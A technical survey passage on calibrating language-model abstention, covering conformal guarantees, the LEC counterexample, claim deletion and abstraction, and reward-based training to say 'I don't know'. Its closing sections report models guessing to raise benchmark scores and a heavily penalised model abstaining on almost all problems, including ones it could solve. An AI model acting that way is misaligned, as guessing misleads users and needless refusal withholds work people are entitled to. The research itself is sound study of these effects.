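Accepting only reliable labels when calibrating a selector could lead to an underestimate of the error rate. Suppose 1,000 answers consist of 800 easy ones with a 10% error rate and 200 hard ones with a 50% error rate, so the overall rate is 18%. If the procedure accepts labels only for the easy answers, the calibration set will have a 10% error rate, even if every accepted label is correct. People would still have to label the other 200 answers, or at least a random sample of them.

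## Different guarantees that share the name of error control

Lee and colleagues call selective risk a false discovery rate. In statistics, that term means a different quantity, an average over batches of selections, and Huang and colleagues use it in that sense for their machine-made labels. Other papers limit an "error rate" or a "hallucination rate" that is neither selective risk nor this average. A system can meet a 5% limit on one of these quantities and exceed it on another.

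### Four error rates for the same companies

Suppose 1,000 companies each draw a calibration set from the same population of questions and pick a threshold, aiming for a selective risk of 5%. For 800 of them, the threshold returns half of all answers, and 4% of those are wrong. The other 200 draw unlucky calibration sets, and their thresholds return only 10% of answers, 20% of which are wrong.

Each company then receives a batch of 100 questions. On average, the 800 companies return a total of 40,000 answers, of which 1,600 are wrong, and the 200 companies return a total of 2,000, of which 400 are wrong. In the table, $D$ is a company's calibration set, $N$ is the number of answers it returns in its batch, and $V$ is the number of those that are wrong.

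| Quantity | Formula | Value here | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk of the threshold in use | $P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{returned}, D)$ | 4% for 800 companies, 20% for 200 | for 80% of companies |
| Expected errors over expected answers | $E[V]/E[N]$ | 4.8% | yes |
| False discovery rate of a batch | $E[V/\max(1,N)]$ | 7.2% | no |
| Joint probability | $P(\text{wrong and returned})$ | 2.0% | yes |

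Only the selective risk of the threshold in use describes a particular company's system. The certification methods described earlier limit that risk with confidence $1-\delta$. Here a fifth of the companies miss the target, so a claim of 95% confidence would be false.

The ratio of expectations pools all the companies, so the 800 good thresholds offset the 200 bad ones. A company with a bad threshold still has an error rate of 20% until it recalibrates. This average is most useful to someone who runs many systems or recalibrates often, because the effects of good and bad calibration sets then balance out.

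The false discovery rate is higher because it averages the companies' own error shares. An unlucky company that returns ten answers counts as much as a lucky one that returns fifty. A batch with no returned answers counts as zero errors, which matters when batches are small. For a threshold fixed before the batch arrives,

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \text{selective risk} \times P(N > 0).$$

If each company received only ten questions, about a third of the unlucky companies would return nothing, and the rate would fall to 5.8%. With one question each, it would be 2.0%, the same as the joint probability. The thresholds are equally bad in all of these cases. (Limits on the running share of errors over a long stream of questions are different again, and come later.)

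### Batches that select almost nothing

*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) warns about those empty batches. The goal there is to select cancer patients who are unlikely to have an adverse event within a certain number of months, so a false discovery is a selected patient who does have the event. Suppose a method selects nobody in 90 of 100 groups of patients, and every patient it selects in the other ten has the event. The false discovery rate is 10%, although every selection was wrong. With 95 empty groups and five bad ones, it would be 5%. The same arithmetic applies to batches of questions.

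Sesia and Svetnik prove a general version of this. The false discovery rate is the average, over calibration sets, of the chance of selecting anyone times the expected event rate when someone is selected. If nearly every batch contains a selection, limiting the false discovery rate is about the same as limiting the average selective risk.

The proposed remedy estimates the chance of selecting anyone by repeatedly redrawing the patients at random from the group, and selects nobody if the estimate is below 90%. This can't raise the false discovery rate, because an empty selection counts as zero. In the example, this rule would stop the selections in all 100 groups.

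The methods were tested on simulated outcomes for real lung cancer patients, with 1,000 patients for calibration, another 1,000 to select from, and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate. The batch method selected the most patients, and its average false discovery rate stayed below the limit. But when it selected very few patients, the event rate among them could exceed 10%.

The same experiment included a method that takes the most permissive threshold whose confidence bound passes, without correcting for the number of thresholds. At three months, it exceeded the limit on about 19% of calibration sets, instead of the allowed 10% or less. Fixed-sequence testing with the same kind of bound stayed within 10%, so the uncorrected search is the likely cause.

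### Conformal Alignment

*Conformal Alignment* (2024) applies the batch approach to generated outputs such as radiology reports. It trains a predictor of whether an output meets a stated criterion, and uses the prediction as the confidence score. It then gives each new output a p-value. With $n$ calibration answers, the p-value of an answer with score $s$ is

$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration answers that are wrong and score at least } s}{n+1}.$$

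This is a slightly cautious estimate of a joint probability, the chance that an answer is wrong and scores at least $s$. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, turns these p-values into a selection. It ranks the $m$ answers in the batch by score and returns the top $k$, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$\frac{m \cdot p_{(k)}}{k} \le \alpha,$$

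where $p_{(k)}$ is the p-value of the answer in position $k$. The top of the fraction estimates how many wrong answers in the batch score that high, and the bottom is how many answers score that high.

With 999 calibration answers, a batch of 200 and a 5% limit on the error share, the p-value at a score of 0.8 is 0.01 if nine wrong calibration answers score at least 0.8. We would then expect about two wrong answers in the batch to score at least 0.8. If 40 answers in the batch score that high, the estimated error share is 2/40, or 5%, and the procedure returns them. If only 30 do, the estimate is 6.7%, which exceeds the limit, so the procedure cannot use 0.8 as its cutoff.

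So whether the user sees an answer depends on which other questions arrived in the same batch. A chatbot that has to reply immediately has a batch of one, and the procedure then returns any answer with a p-value of at most 5%. This limits only the joint probability that an answer is wrong and is returned. If the procedure returns 20% of all answers, up to about a quarter of those could be wrong.

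In their paper on COIN (see the section on certification), Wang and colleagues argue that Conformal Alignment is slow because it compares each new answer with the whole calibration set, and that it rejects many correct answers. The speed problem seems minor, since one can sort the calibration scores once and then look up each new score quickly.

In the COIN paper's tests, COIN kept more correct answers than Conformal Alignment. But the two methods have different guarantees, because COIN limits the selective risk of the threshold in use, even though the paper calls it a false discovery rate. Sesia and Svetnik found the opposite order, with the batch method selecting more than the high-probability methods. COIN's uncorrected search for a threshold may explain part of its advantage over Conformal Alignment.

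### Wrong and returned

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), the language model rates how similar its own sampled answers are and abstains when they don't agree enough. The paper offers a guarantee on the "hallucination rate", which could mean the share of all questions that get a hallucinated answer or the share of given answers that are hallucinated.

The guarantee is almost certainly on the joint probability, meaning the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes the approach as using conformal risk control to choose the threshold, so that the model together with its abstention rule hallucinates at a rate below $\alpha$. In its standard form, conformal risk control works only for a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Counting answers that are both wrong and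 returned gives such a loss, because withholding an answer can only remove an error. Selective risk does not meet this condition because it can rise, as it did with the ten answers at the start.

For this loss, conformal risk control takes the most permissive threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers returned} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

When the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, a 5% limit with 999 calibration answers allows 49 wrong answers, however many right answers the system returns. With 49 errors, the selective risk, or share of returned answers that are wrong, would be about 6% if the system returned 800 answers and 49% if it returned 100. A system can therefore meet the limit by seldom answering, and a model that is wrong on 4% of all questions would normally never have to abstain.

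The joint probability is the right quantity for someone who counts mistakes per question asked. A help desk that receives 10,000 questions a day, with a joint probability of 2%, can expect 200 wrong answers a day. Dividing the joint probability by the coverage gives the selective risk, so a joint probability of at most 2% and a coverage of at least 40% give a selective risk of at most 5%.

### Linear expectation constraints

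High-probability bounds cost coverage because they guard against unlucky calibration sets. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, try to avoid this cost by limiting expected errors over expected answers instead. (Zhiyuan Wang is the first author of both this paper and the one on COIN.) As shown earlier, this ratio is at most $\alpha$ exactly when a single average is at most zero:

$$P(\text{wrong and returned}) - \alpha\,P(\text{returned}) \le 0.$$

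A right answer that the system returns contributes $-\alpha$ to this average, a wrong one contributes $1-\alpha$, and a withheld answer contributes 0. LEC (linear expectation constraints) goes through the calibration answers from most to least confident and keeps a running total of these contributions. It picks the most permissive threshold at which the total is at most $-1$. If no threshold meets this condition, it withholds every answer.

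This test is much easier to pass than the exact binomial bound. For a limit of 5%, LEC needs 20 accepted answers with no errors, 40 with one error or 60 with two. The exact bound at 95% confidence needs 59, 93 and 124 for the same error counts. The paper reports that LEC kept more correct answers than COIN-style bounds, with a gain of 9% on TriviaQA. It also extends the method to a pair of models. The second model gets the questions on which the first is too uncertain, and one running total covers the answers from both.

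Under the theorem for a single model, the ratio is at most $\alpha$ whenever the calibration answers and the new one are exchangeable. Its proof uses the argument behind conformal risk control, which starts by supposing that the calibration set also includes the new answer. The $-1$ accounts for the largest loss one extra answer could add, so a threshold that passes without the new answer is at least as strict as the one that all the answers would give. If a stricter threshold can never raise the loss, the new answer's expected loss stays within the limit.

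LEC's running total, by contrast, can rise or fall as the threshold becomes more permissive. With $\alpha = 0.2$, each right answer lowers the total by 0.2 and each wrong one raises it by 0.8, so it takes four right answers to offset one error. The total can therefore pass the test, fail it and pass again as the threshold loosens. A stricter threshold may have a higher loss, so the proof no longer works.

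### The counterexample

Zhiyuan Wang, Ye and colleagues found a population for which the promise does not hold. The questions are independent, the target error rate is 20%, and there are 25 calibration answers. The model's answers, ranked from most to least confident, fall into four bands.

| Position in the ranking | Answers | Change in average loss | Average loss if the system stops here | Selective risk |
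|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | all right | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0% |
| 10% to 20% | all wrong | +0.08 | +0.06 | 50% |
| 20% to 60% | all right | −0.08 | −0.02 | 16.7% |
| 60% to 100% | all wrong | +0.32 | +0.30 | 50% |

A threshold is safe if it returns at most 12.5% of all answers, or between 50% and 62.5%. LEC has to choose a threshold in one of these ranges using a calibration set of 25 answers. Here is what it does with three possible calibration sets.

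| Answers in each band, from the top | Where LEC stops | Typical coverage | True selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 10, 10 | no threshold passes | 0% | none |
| 3, 2, 10, 10 | end of the 20%–60% band | 56% | 18% |
| 3, 0, 11, 11 | two answers into the last band | 67% | 25% |

In the last of these sets, no calibration answer fell in the band of confident errors, so the running total is too low and LEC goes too far down the ranking. Calibration sets with too many confident errors don't balance this out, because on most of them LEC withholds every answer, which adds nothing to the average. LEC therefore returns answers disproportionately on calibration sets that make the model look better than it is.

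Using exact arithmetic, Wang, Ye and colleagues averaged over all 3,276 ways in which 25 answers can fall into the four bands. LEC returns nothing for 54% of calibration sets. Its average coverage is 26.0% and its average loss is 0.0021, which gives

$$0.20 + \frac{0.0021}{0.26} \approx 20.8\%.$$

The target was 20%, so the theorem is false as stated. LEC correctly rewrites the ratio as an average but uses the result incorrectly to choose a threshold from data.

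An excess of 0.8 percentage points is small, and Wang, Ye and colleagues tried 33 settings before choosing this one, so the example doesn't show that LEC usually fails. They also ran LEC on three question-answering data sets with four models and five targets. Its error rate was above the target in 21 of the 60 combinations. The excess was clear, given the variation between random splits, in only four of them, all on TriviaQA.

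The largest excess was for Qwen2.5-7B with a 5% target, where 7.3% of the returned answers were wrong. LEC returned only 2.6% of the answers, so an average loss of 0.0006 was enough to raise the error rate 2.3 percentage points above the target.

### Measuring how far the threshold jumps

The calibration sets 2, 3, 10, 10 and 3, 2, 10, 10 differ by a single answer, but LEC's coverage goes from zero to 56%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, by Anastasios Angelopoulos, shows that this kind of instability prevents the calibration data from providing a guarantee.

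His argument compares two ways of choosing a threshold. One uses all $n+1$ answers, including the new one, which nobody can do in practice because the new answer has no label yet. The other leaves one answer out, chooses the threshold from the rest, and measures the loss on the answer left out. Averaged over all the answers, the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\bigl[\ell_i(\hat\tau_{-i}) - \ell_i(\hat\tau_{\text{all}})\bigr],$$

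where $\ell_i$ is the loss on answer $i$, $\hat\tau_{-i}$ is the threshold chosen without it, and $\hat\tau_{\text{all}}$ is the threshold chosen with everything. If the expected difference is at most $\beta$, and the threshold chosen with everything has an expected loss of at most $\alpha-\beta$, then the threshold used in practice has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$. For a loss that never rises with a stricter threshold, $\beta$ is zero, and this becomes ordinary conformal risk control.

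In the counterexample, the threshold chosen using all the answers has an average loss of $-0.0227$, but leaving one answer out adds 0.0248, which makes the loss positive, at 0.0021.

For abstention, Angelopoulos proves that

$$\beta = \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

is large enough, where $K$ is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one answer is removed. $K$ is small if the running error rate crosses $\alpha$ quickly and stays on the other side. It can be large if the error rate hovers just above $\alpha$ over a long stretch of the ranking, because a single answer then decides where the threshold lands.

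Nobody knows $E[K]$ or the true difference in advance. Angelopoulos estimates the difference with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on new data sets drawn at random from the calibration set. He leaves it to future work to prove that this estimate is reliable, so the corrected method has no complete guarantee.

In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 10%, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy on the returned answers was very slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test, at 90% confidence, was much more conservative.

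The paper's corollary for selective accuracy adds $\beta$ directly to the permitted error rate. Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that the bound on the loss doesn't by itself justify this, because one must first divide $\beta$ by the coverage, as before. After this division, a $\beta$ of 0.006 adds 0.75 percentage points at 80% coverage and 12 points at 5% coverage.

### Searching from a safe starting point

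Wang, Ye and colleagues avoid estimating $\beta$ by limiting how far the threshold can move. They start from a certified threshold, called an anchor, whose average loss is at most $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the margin described earlier. This margin leaves room for the search to accept riskier answers.

Suppose the final threshold may go at most $h$ calibration answers past the anchor. Since the new answer is equally likely to take any position among the $n+1$ answers, the chance that it falls within this window is at most $h/(n+1)$. Even if every answer in the window were wrong, the window would add at most $(1-\alpha)h/(n+1)$ to the average loss. The total therefore stays at or below zero as long as

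$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{h}{n+1} \le \eta\,(1-q),$$

where $q$ is a bound on the chance that the anchor itself fails the test on the final calibration set. The method checks every threshold in the window, including those beyond a failure, and takes the most permissive one with a running total of at most zero.

For Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the certified margin at a 20% target was about 0.082. With 2,738 final calibration answers, this allowed a window of 279. In the counterexample, the top 10% of the ranking is a safe anchor with a margin of 0.02, and the formula gives $h = 0$, so the method stays at 10% coverage and makes no errors.

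The resulting guarantee combines a confidence level with an average. With 95% confidence over the data that certify the anchor, the ratio of expected errors to expected answers is at most $\alpha$. Both expectations average over final calibration sets, so the threshold a company gets from its own set could have a selective risk above the target.

The table shows coverage at a 20% target, with the selective risk in brackets, across 100 random splits. The Learn then Test column uses the same number of labels as the anchored search and tests 20 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction.

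| Data and model | Anchor | Anchored search | LEC | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 67.3% (5.4%) | 77.5% (7.8%) | 100.0% (16.0%) | 99.9% (16.0%) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6% (4.1%) | 92.8% (7.8%) | 99.8% (10.4%) | 99.6% (10.3%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 37.2% (9.9%) | 39.0% (10.4%) | 63.8% (20.2%) | 57.7% (16.9%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% (12.2%) | 0.4% (12.2%) | 34.7% (19.9%) | 27.9% (15.6%) |

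On CommonsenseQA, the search added about 10 answers per 100 questions. Of these, 23.4% were wrong, which is more than the target allows on average, but the anchor's margin offset the excess. On TriviaQA, the margins were too small for the search to add many answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, Wang, Ye and colleagues could certify an anchor in only two of the 100 splits.

The method is very conservative. Qwen2.5-32B gets only 16% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong, so it could answer all of them and meet the 20% target, yet the anchored search withholds more than a fifth of its answers. This is partly because the method assumes that every answer in the window could be wrong, but the choice of anchor matters more in this case. Wang, Ye and colleagues pick the anchor with the largest margin. When they instead started from the most permissive anchor that passed, coverage rose to almost 100%, with 16.0%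 of answers wrong. They also tried a version based on a bound on how far the threshold jumps, which was even stricter and returned nothing for any of the four models on TriviaQA at the same target.

Learn then Test had higher coverage than the anchored search in 51 of the 60 combinations, and both returned nothing in three. In the remaining six, the anchored search led by at most 0.25 percentage points. Learn then Test also gives the stronger guarantee for a company with a single system, because it limits the selective risk of the threshold the company will use. Wang, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it may be the better choice for a fixed deployment.

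## Leaving out part of an answer

The guarantees so far apply to whole answers, which the system either returns or withholds. This suits a name or a date, but not a biography that makes 20 claims. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that the whole text is right is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. For the whole text to have a 95% chance of being right, each claim would need a 99.7% chance. Real errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently. With the same 2% error rate, the share of texts without errors could range from 60%, if no text had more than one error, to 98%, if a few texts were wrong throughout.

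Withholding a whole text because of one doubtful claim also discards its correct claims. Three alternatives each limit a different kind of error.

| Method | What the reader gets | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal factuality | a shorter text | the chance that the text contains any unsupported claim |
| Selective abstraction | a less specific text | the share of claims that are wrong |
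| Conformal language modeling | several texts | the chance that none of them is acceptable |

Suppose a model writes this about an invented architect: "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish architect. She was born in Malmö on 4 March 1921, designed the city library in Lund and won a national prize in 1968." The text makes six claims, and all are right except the date of birth, which should be 9 March 1921.

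| Claim | Confidence score | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| was an architect | 0.98 | yes |
| was Swedish | 0.95 | yes |
| was born in Malmö | 0.85 | yes |
| designed the library | 0.75 | yes |
| was born on 4 March 1921 | 0.60 | no |
| won a national prize in 1968 | 0.40 | yes |

### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents conformal factuality, a method that deletes low-scoring claims from a model's answer.

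1. A language model splits each answer into claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The best score in their tests comes from sampling five more answers, adding 1 for each that supports the claim and subtracting 1 for each that contradicts it.
3. People label the claims in the calibration answers. For each answer, the method records the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim, or the lowest possible score if every claim has support.
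4. The method sorts the $n$ recorded scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\rho) \rceil$, where $\rho$ is the permitted chance that a final text contains an unsupported claim.
5. The system deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the threshold, and a language model joins the rest into prose.

With 99 calibration biographies and $\rho = 20\%$, the threshold is the 80th lowest recorded score. If that score is 0.70, the date of birth and the prize are removed from the Lindqvist biography. The reader still learns that she was a Swedish architect who was born in Malmö and designed the library. These claims are all correct, but the removed claim about the prize was also true.

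The new answer's own recorded score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being at or below the threshold. In that case, the deletions remove every unsupported claim. The guaranteed 80% is an average over calibration sets, so the rate can be lower for an unlucky set. With 25 calibration answers, about 9% of sets would give a threshold at which fewer than 70% of texts are free of unsupported claims.

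Here a text is right if the reference entails it, whereas Lee and colleagues require the text to entail the reference. Deleting a claim therefore can't make a right text wrong, and an empty text counts as right.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, now several generations old, with 50 prompts from each of three data sets. Between 25% and 30% of the original biographies had no unsupported claims. Deleting about half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. On Natural Questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, deleting only a tenth produced a similar gain. These figures are rough, because with 50 prompts a measured rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

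Later methods don't all limit the same quantity. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still requires every remaining claim to be supported, and also counts an irrelevant claim as a failure. *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers questions about images, limits the expected share of kept claims that are unsupported. This guarantee is much weaker for long texts. Under a 5% limit, every text could contain 20 claims with one unsupported, so no text would be fully supported.

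### Keeping more text with a weaker promise

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that the original conformal factuality method was less reliable on some topics than others. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. The method's error rate varied with how many views a person's page received, so good results on famous people could hide poor results on obscure people.

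Their version lets the threshold depend on features of the question and holds the error rate at its target within each group chosen in advance. It kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. But the confidence scores were too weak to rule out all errors without deleting most of the text, so the main biography experiments allowed up to three false claims per text.

They also tried to delete fewer claims. On medical questions, with a 90% chance of leaving no unsupported claims, filtering with the original score kept 24% of the claims on average. Filtering with a weighted combination of four scores, trained to keep as many claims as possible, raised this to 39%.

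The other remedy was to let the promised probability vary from question to question. Cherian and colleagues choose a probability at which they expect to keep at least 70% of the claims, and report it to the user. When GPT-3.5-Turbo explained how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured ones.

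This doesn't make the vaccine answer safer. A reader who sees "63%" knows there is a 37% chance of at least one unsupported claim, but not which claims might be unsupported. The labels were also less reliable than a doctor's judgment, because GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each claim against a reference answer, and a language model had written some of those references.

### Making a claim less specific

A model is often unsure of a detail but right about the broader fact. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The telescope had taken such pictures, but they weren't the first. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes selective abstraction, which replaces a doubtful claim with a vaguer one.

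The model splits its text into claims and outputs a confidence score for each. For every claim below the threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, each of which should follow logically from the one before. The last version omits the claim entirely. The model outputs a confidence score for each version, and the system picks the most specific one above the threshold. Finally, the model joins the chosen claims into a new text.

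With a threshold of 0.70, the two doubtful claims about Lindqvist might change like this:

| Version | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| born on 4 March 1921 | 0.60 | too uncertain |
| born in March 1921 | 0.80 | chosen |
| won a national prize in 1968 | 0.40 | too uncertain |
| won a national prize in the 1960s | 0.55 | too uncertain |
| won a national prize | 0.75 | chosen |

The new biography is right and keeps part of both claims that conformal factuality deleted.

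To compare such texts, Goren and colleagues redefine coverage as the share of information kept. They measure the information in a claim about a person by how few people it fits:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of people the claim fits})}{\log(\text{number of people})}.$$

Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information. The measure depends on what Wikidata lists and doesn't account for what the reader wanted to know.

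Goren and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. They plotted the share of unsupported claims against coverage and compared the areas under the curves, where a smaller area is better. With abstraction, the area was on average 21% smaller than with deletion for biographies and 13% smaller for the other questions. Abstraction's average advantage over simply rewriting each doubtful claim, without a graded series, was only 7% for biographies and 8% for the other questions, and for one model on biographies the simpler method was slightly better. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rewriting claims instead of deleting them.

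In a manual check of 582 steps from 150 series, 96% of the steps produced a version that was less specific than the previous one and followed from it. The other 22 steps could have affected up to 15% of the series.

For each calibration claim, the method finds the lowest threshold at which the version it chooses is right. It then takes a quantile of these thresholds to meet the error limit. Some claims have no correct version, so the method apparently has to count deleting them as right. If so, the limit applies to the share of original claims that end up wrong. For example, if a text starts with 100 claims, and the method deletes 40 and leaves six wrong ones, the error rate is 6% of the original claims but 10% of the 60 claims the reader sees.

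In tests that used 30% of the prompts for calibration, the error rate was close to the target on average but varied between calibration sets. For biographies, 30% was only about 55 prompts. Each prompt supplied many claims, but claims about the same person are often right or wrong together.

### What remains can still mislead

Both methods judge claims one at a time, and a text can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Mohri and Hashimoto asked GPT-4 for a biography of John Estes. It listed four people with that name and said it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered text described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes and dropped the warning.

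Selective abstraction produced a similar problem in an answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising campaign for research into the disease ALS. According to the original answer, the campaign raised \$115 million in eight weeks and "an additional \$2.8 million" later. At a confidence threshold of 90 out of 100, the revised answer included only the \$2.8 million, which a reader would naturally take as the total.

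Joining the remaining claims can also cause problems. A biography of the para-athlete Sharad Kumar lost the sentence about his polio but still said he took up sport "despite his condition", without naming the condition. The guarantee for the final prose assumes that joining claims neither adds nor removes any. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that using a language model to repair the text can introduce new false claims. It proposes sampling whole texts from a region where confidence is high, so that they need no repair.

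Claims in an argument depend on each other more strictly than claims in a biography do. If a proof says "$x = 3$, so $x^2 = 9$" and the system deletes the first part, the second is no longer justified. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that judging claims separately works for biographies but fails for reasoning. It describes an earlier remedy, coherent factuality, which keeps a step only if the steps that support it are also kept. This requires correct information about which steps depend on which, which may not be available.

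Conformal factuality sometimes leaves almost nothing of an answer. It replaced the biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera with an admission of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine. Under the guarantee, this counts as a success, just as withholding an answer does.

Vague claims can hide the same loss. At a threshold of 98, a biography of the film director George Cukor included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." The text kept 18% of the original information, and 17% of its claims were still unsupported. At a threshold of 75, it kept 68% of the information but still gave his year of death as 1993, ten years too late. The model was instructed to omit vague or uninformative statements when joining the claims, but it kept the one about his age. In a separate evaluation, people and language models generally preferred the abstracted texts to the originals,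 so most results were presumably more useful than this biography.

### Returning several answers

In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) return a set of answers and leave the text of each unchanged. Their system samples one answer at a time and adds it to the set unless it has a low quality score or too closely resembles an answer already there. It stops when a score for the whole set reaches a threshold, or after a fixed number of samples.

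If each sample had an independent 40% chance of being acceptable, five samples would include an acceptable one 92% of the time. Real samples are not independent, so Quach and colleagues use Learn then Test to choose the three thresholds for similarity, quality and stopping. With a chosen level of confidence over the draw of the calibration set, these thresholds produce answer sets that contain an acceptable answer with at least the required probability. This limits the risk for the thresholds in use, whereas conformal factuality limits only the average risk over calibration sets.

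For Lindqvist, the first sample might give her birthday as 4 March and the second as 9 March, with otherwise identical wording. A strict similarity rule would discard the second as a duplicate, even though it is the only correct one. If this happens often, calibration keeps the guarantee by setting a looser rule, but the reader then gets more near-copies.

In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average share of sets without an acceptable answer stayed within the target. The tests used models from 2023 or earlier and up to 20 samples per question. A summary counted as acceptable if enough of its wording overlapped with a human summary, so an acceptable summary could still contain a false statement.

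More samples don't help if the model never produces a right answer. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) expresses this as a condition on the threshold: the set contains a right answer only if the threshold admits the best-scoring right candidate. If there is no right candidate, no threshold can meet this condition.

The reader still has to choose an answer from the set. A set of ten biographies satisfies the guarantee even if nine are wrong, and nothing in it identifies the right one. A radiologist can compare several draft reports with the X-ray and pick the best, but someone who asked for Lindqvist's birthday because they didn't know it can't tell whether to pick 4 March or 9 March.

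Quach and colleagues therefore also select individual sentences from the set, using a second threshold that limits the chance of including any wrong sentence.

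## Training the language model itself to abstain

So far the selector has been separate from the language model. A developer can instead train the model itself to write "I don't know". Coverage and selective risk are defined the same way for such a model, but there is no threshold to adjust.

### The break-even point

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, and an abstention earns 0. (Here $\lambda$ is a penalty, not a threshold.) If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is

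$$p - \lambda(1-p),$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The break-even chance is 50% for $\lambda = 1$, 75% for $\lambda = 3$ and 90% for $\lambda = 9$. This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of $1/(1+\lambda)$.

Most tests of language models use $\lambda = 0$, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know" and a model raises its average score by guessing, however small its chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models make things up, since developers optimise them to do well on such tests. They want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, and they think adding more tests for hallucination won't solve the problem.

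Like any penalty on errors, $\lambda$ doesn't cap the error rate. Even with $\lambda = 9$, a model that overestimates the probability that its answers are correct could be wrong on far more than 10% of them.

### Announcing the penalty in the prompt

A developer can also state the points for each outcome in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Zong and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, offering 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With these points, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. A model that answered only in those cases would be wrong on at most 30% of its answers, but GPT-5 mini was wrong on 41.8%.

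Increasing the stated penalty from 1 point to 100 raises the break-even chance of being right to 99.4%, but the error rate stayed about the same, at 42.5%. A larger reward for abstaining had more effect. With 40 points for abstaining and only 1 for a right answer, abstaining always scores higher, and the error rate fell to 28.5%. The model still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right, so the stated points influence it, but it doesn't use them to calculate whether to answer.

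### Training with a reward for abstaining

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the points as rewards in training. On multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, while the reward for abstaining varied between experiments. If abstaining earns $a$, the break-even chance of being right is $(1+a)/2$. The error rates in the table, calculated from the paper's results, are the share of given answers that were wrong.

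| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite-3.3-2B: abstains | Error rate | Qwen3-4B: abstains | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 51% | 0% | 39% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 50% | 6.5% | 36% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 29% | 16% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | none | 41% | 18% |

The same reward of 0.3 produced a cautious model in one case and a useless one in the other. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered every question and got 32.5% wrong, and only the highest reward clearly improved on that error rate. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

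Before training, Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and it kept answering everything. To fix this, Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. It then abstained on 39% of problems, but not the right ones, since 43% of its remaining answers were wrong, compared with 34% for the version that answered everything.

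### How a penalty can silence a model

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about 70% of a set of school mathematics problems, so answering all of them breaks even at a penalty of about 2.34 per wrong answer. At four times that penalty, two training runs each produced a model that abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including every problem the original model had solved in all eight tries. At 0.8 times the break-even penalty, the trained model abstained on 3%.

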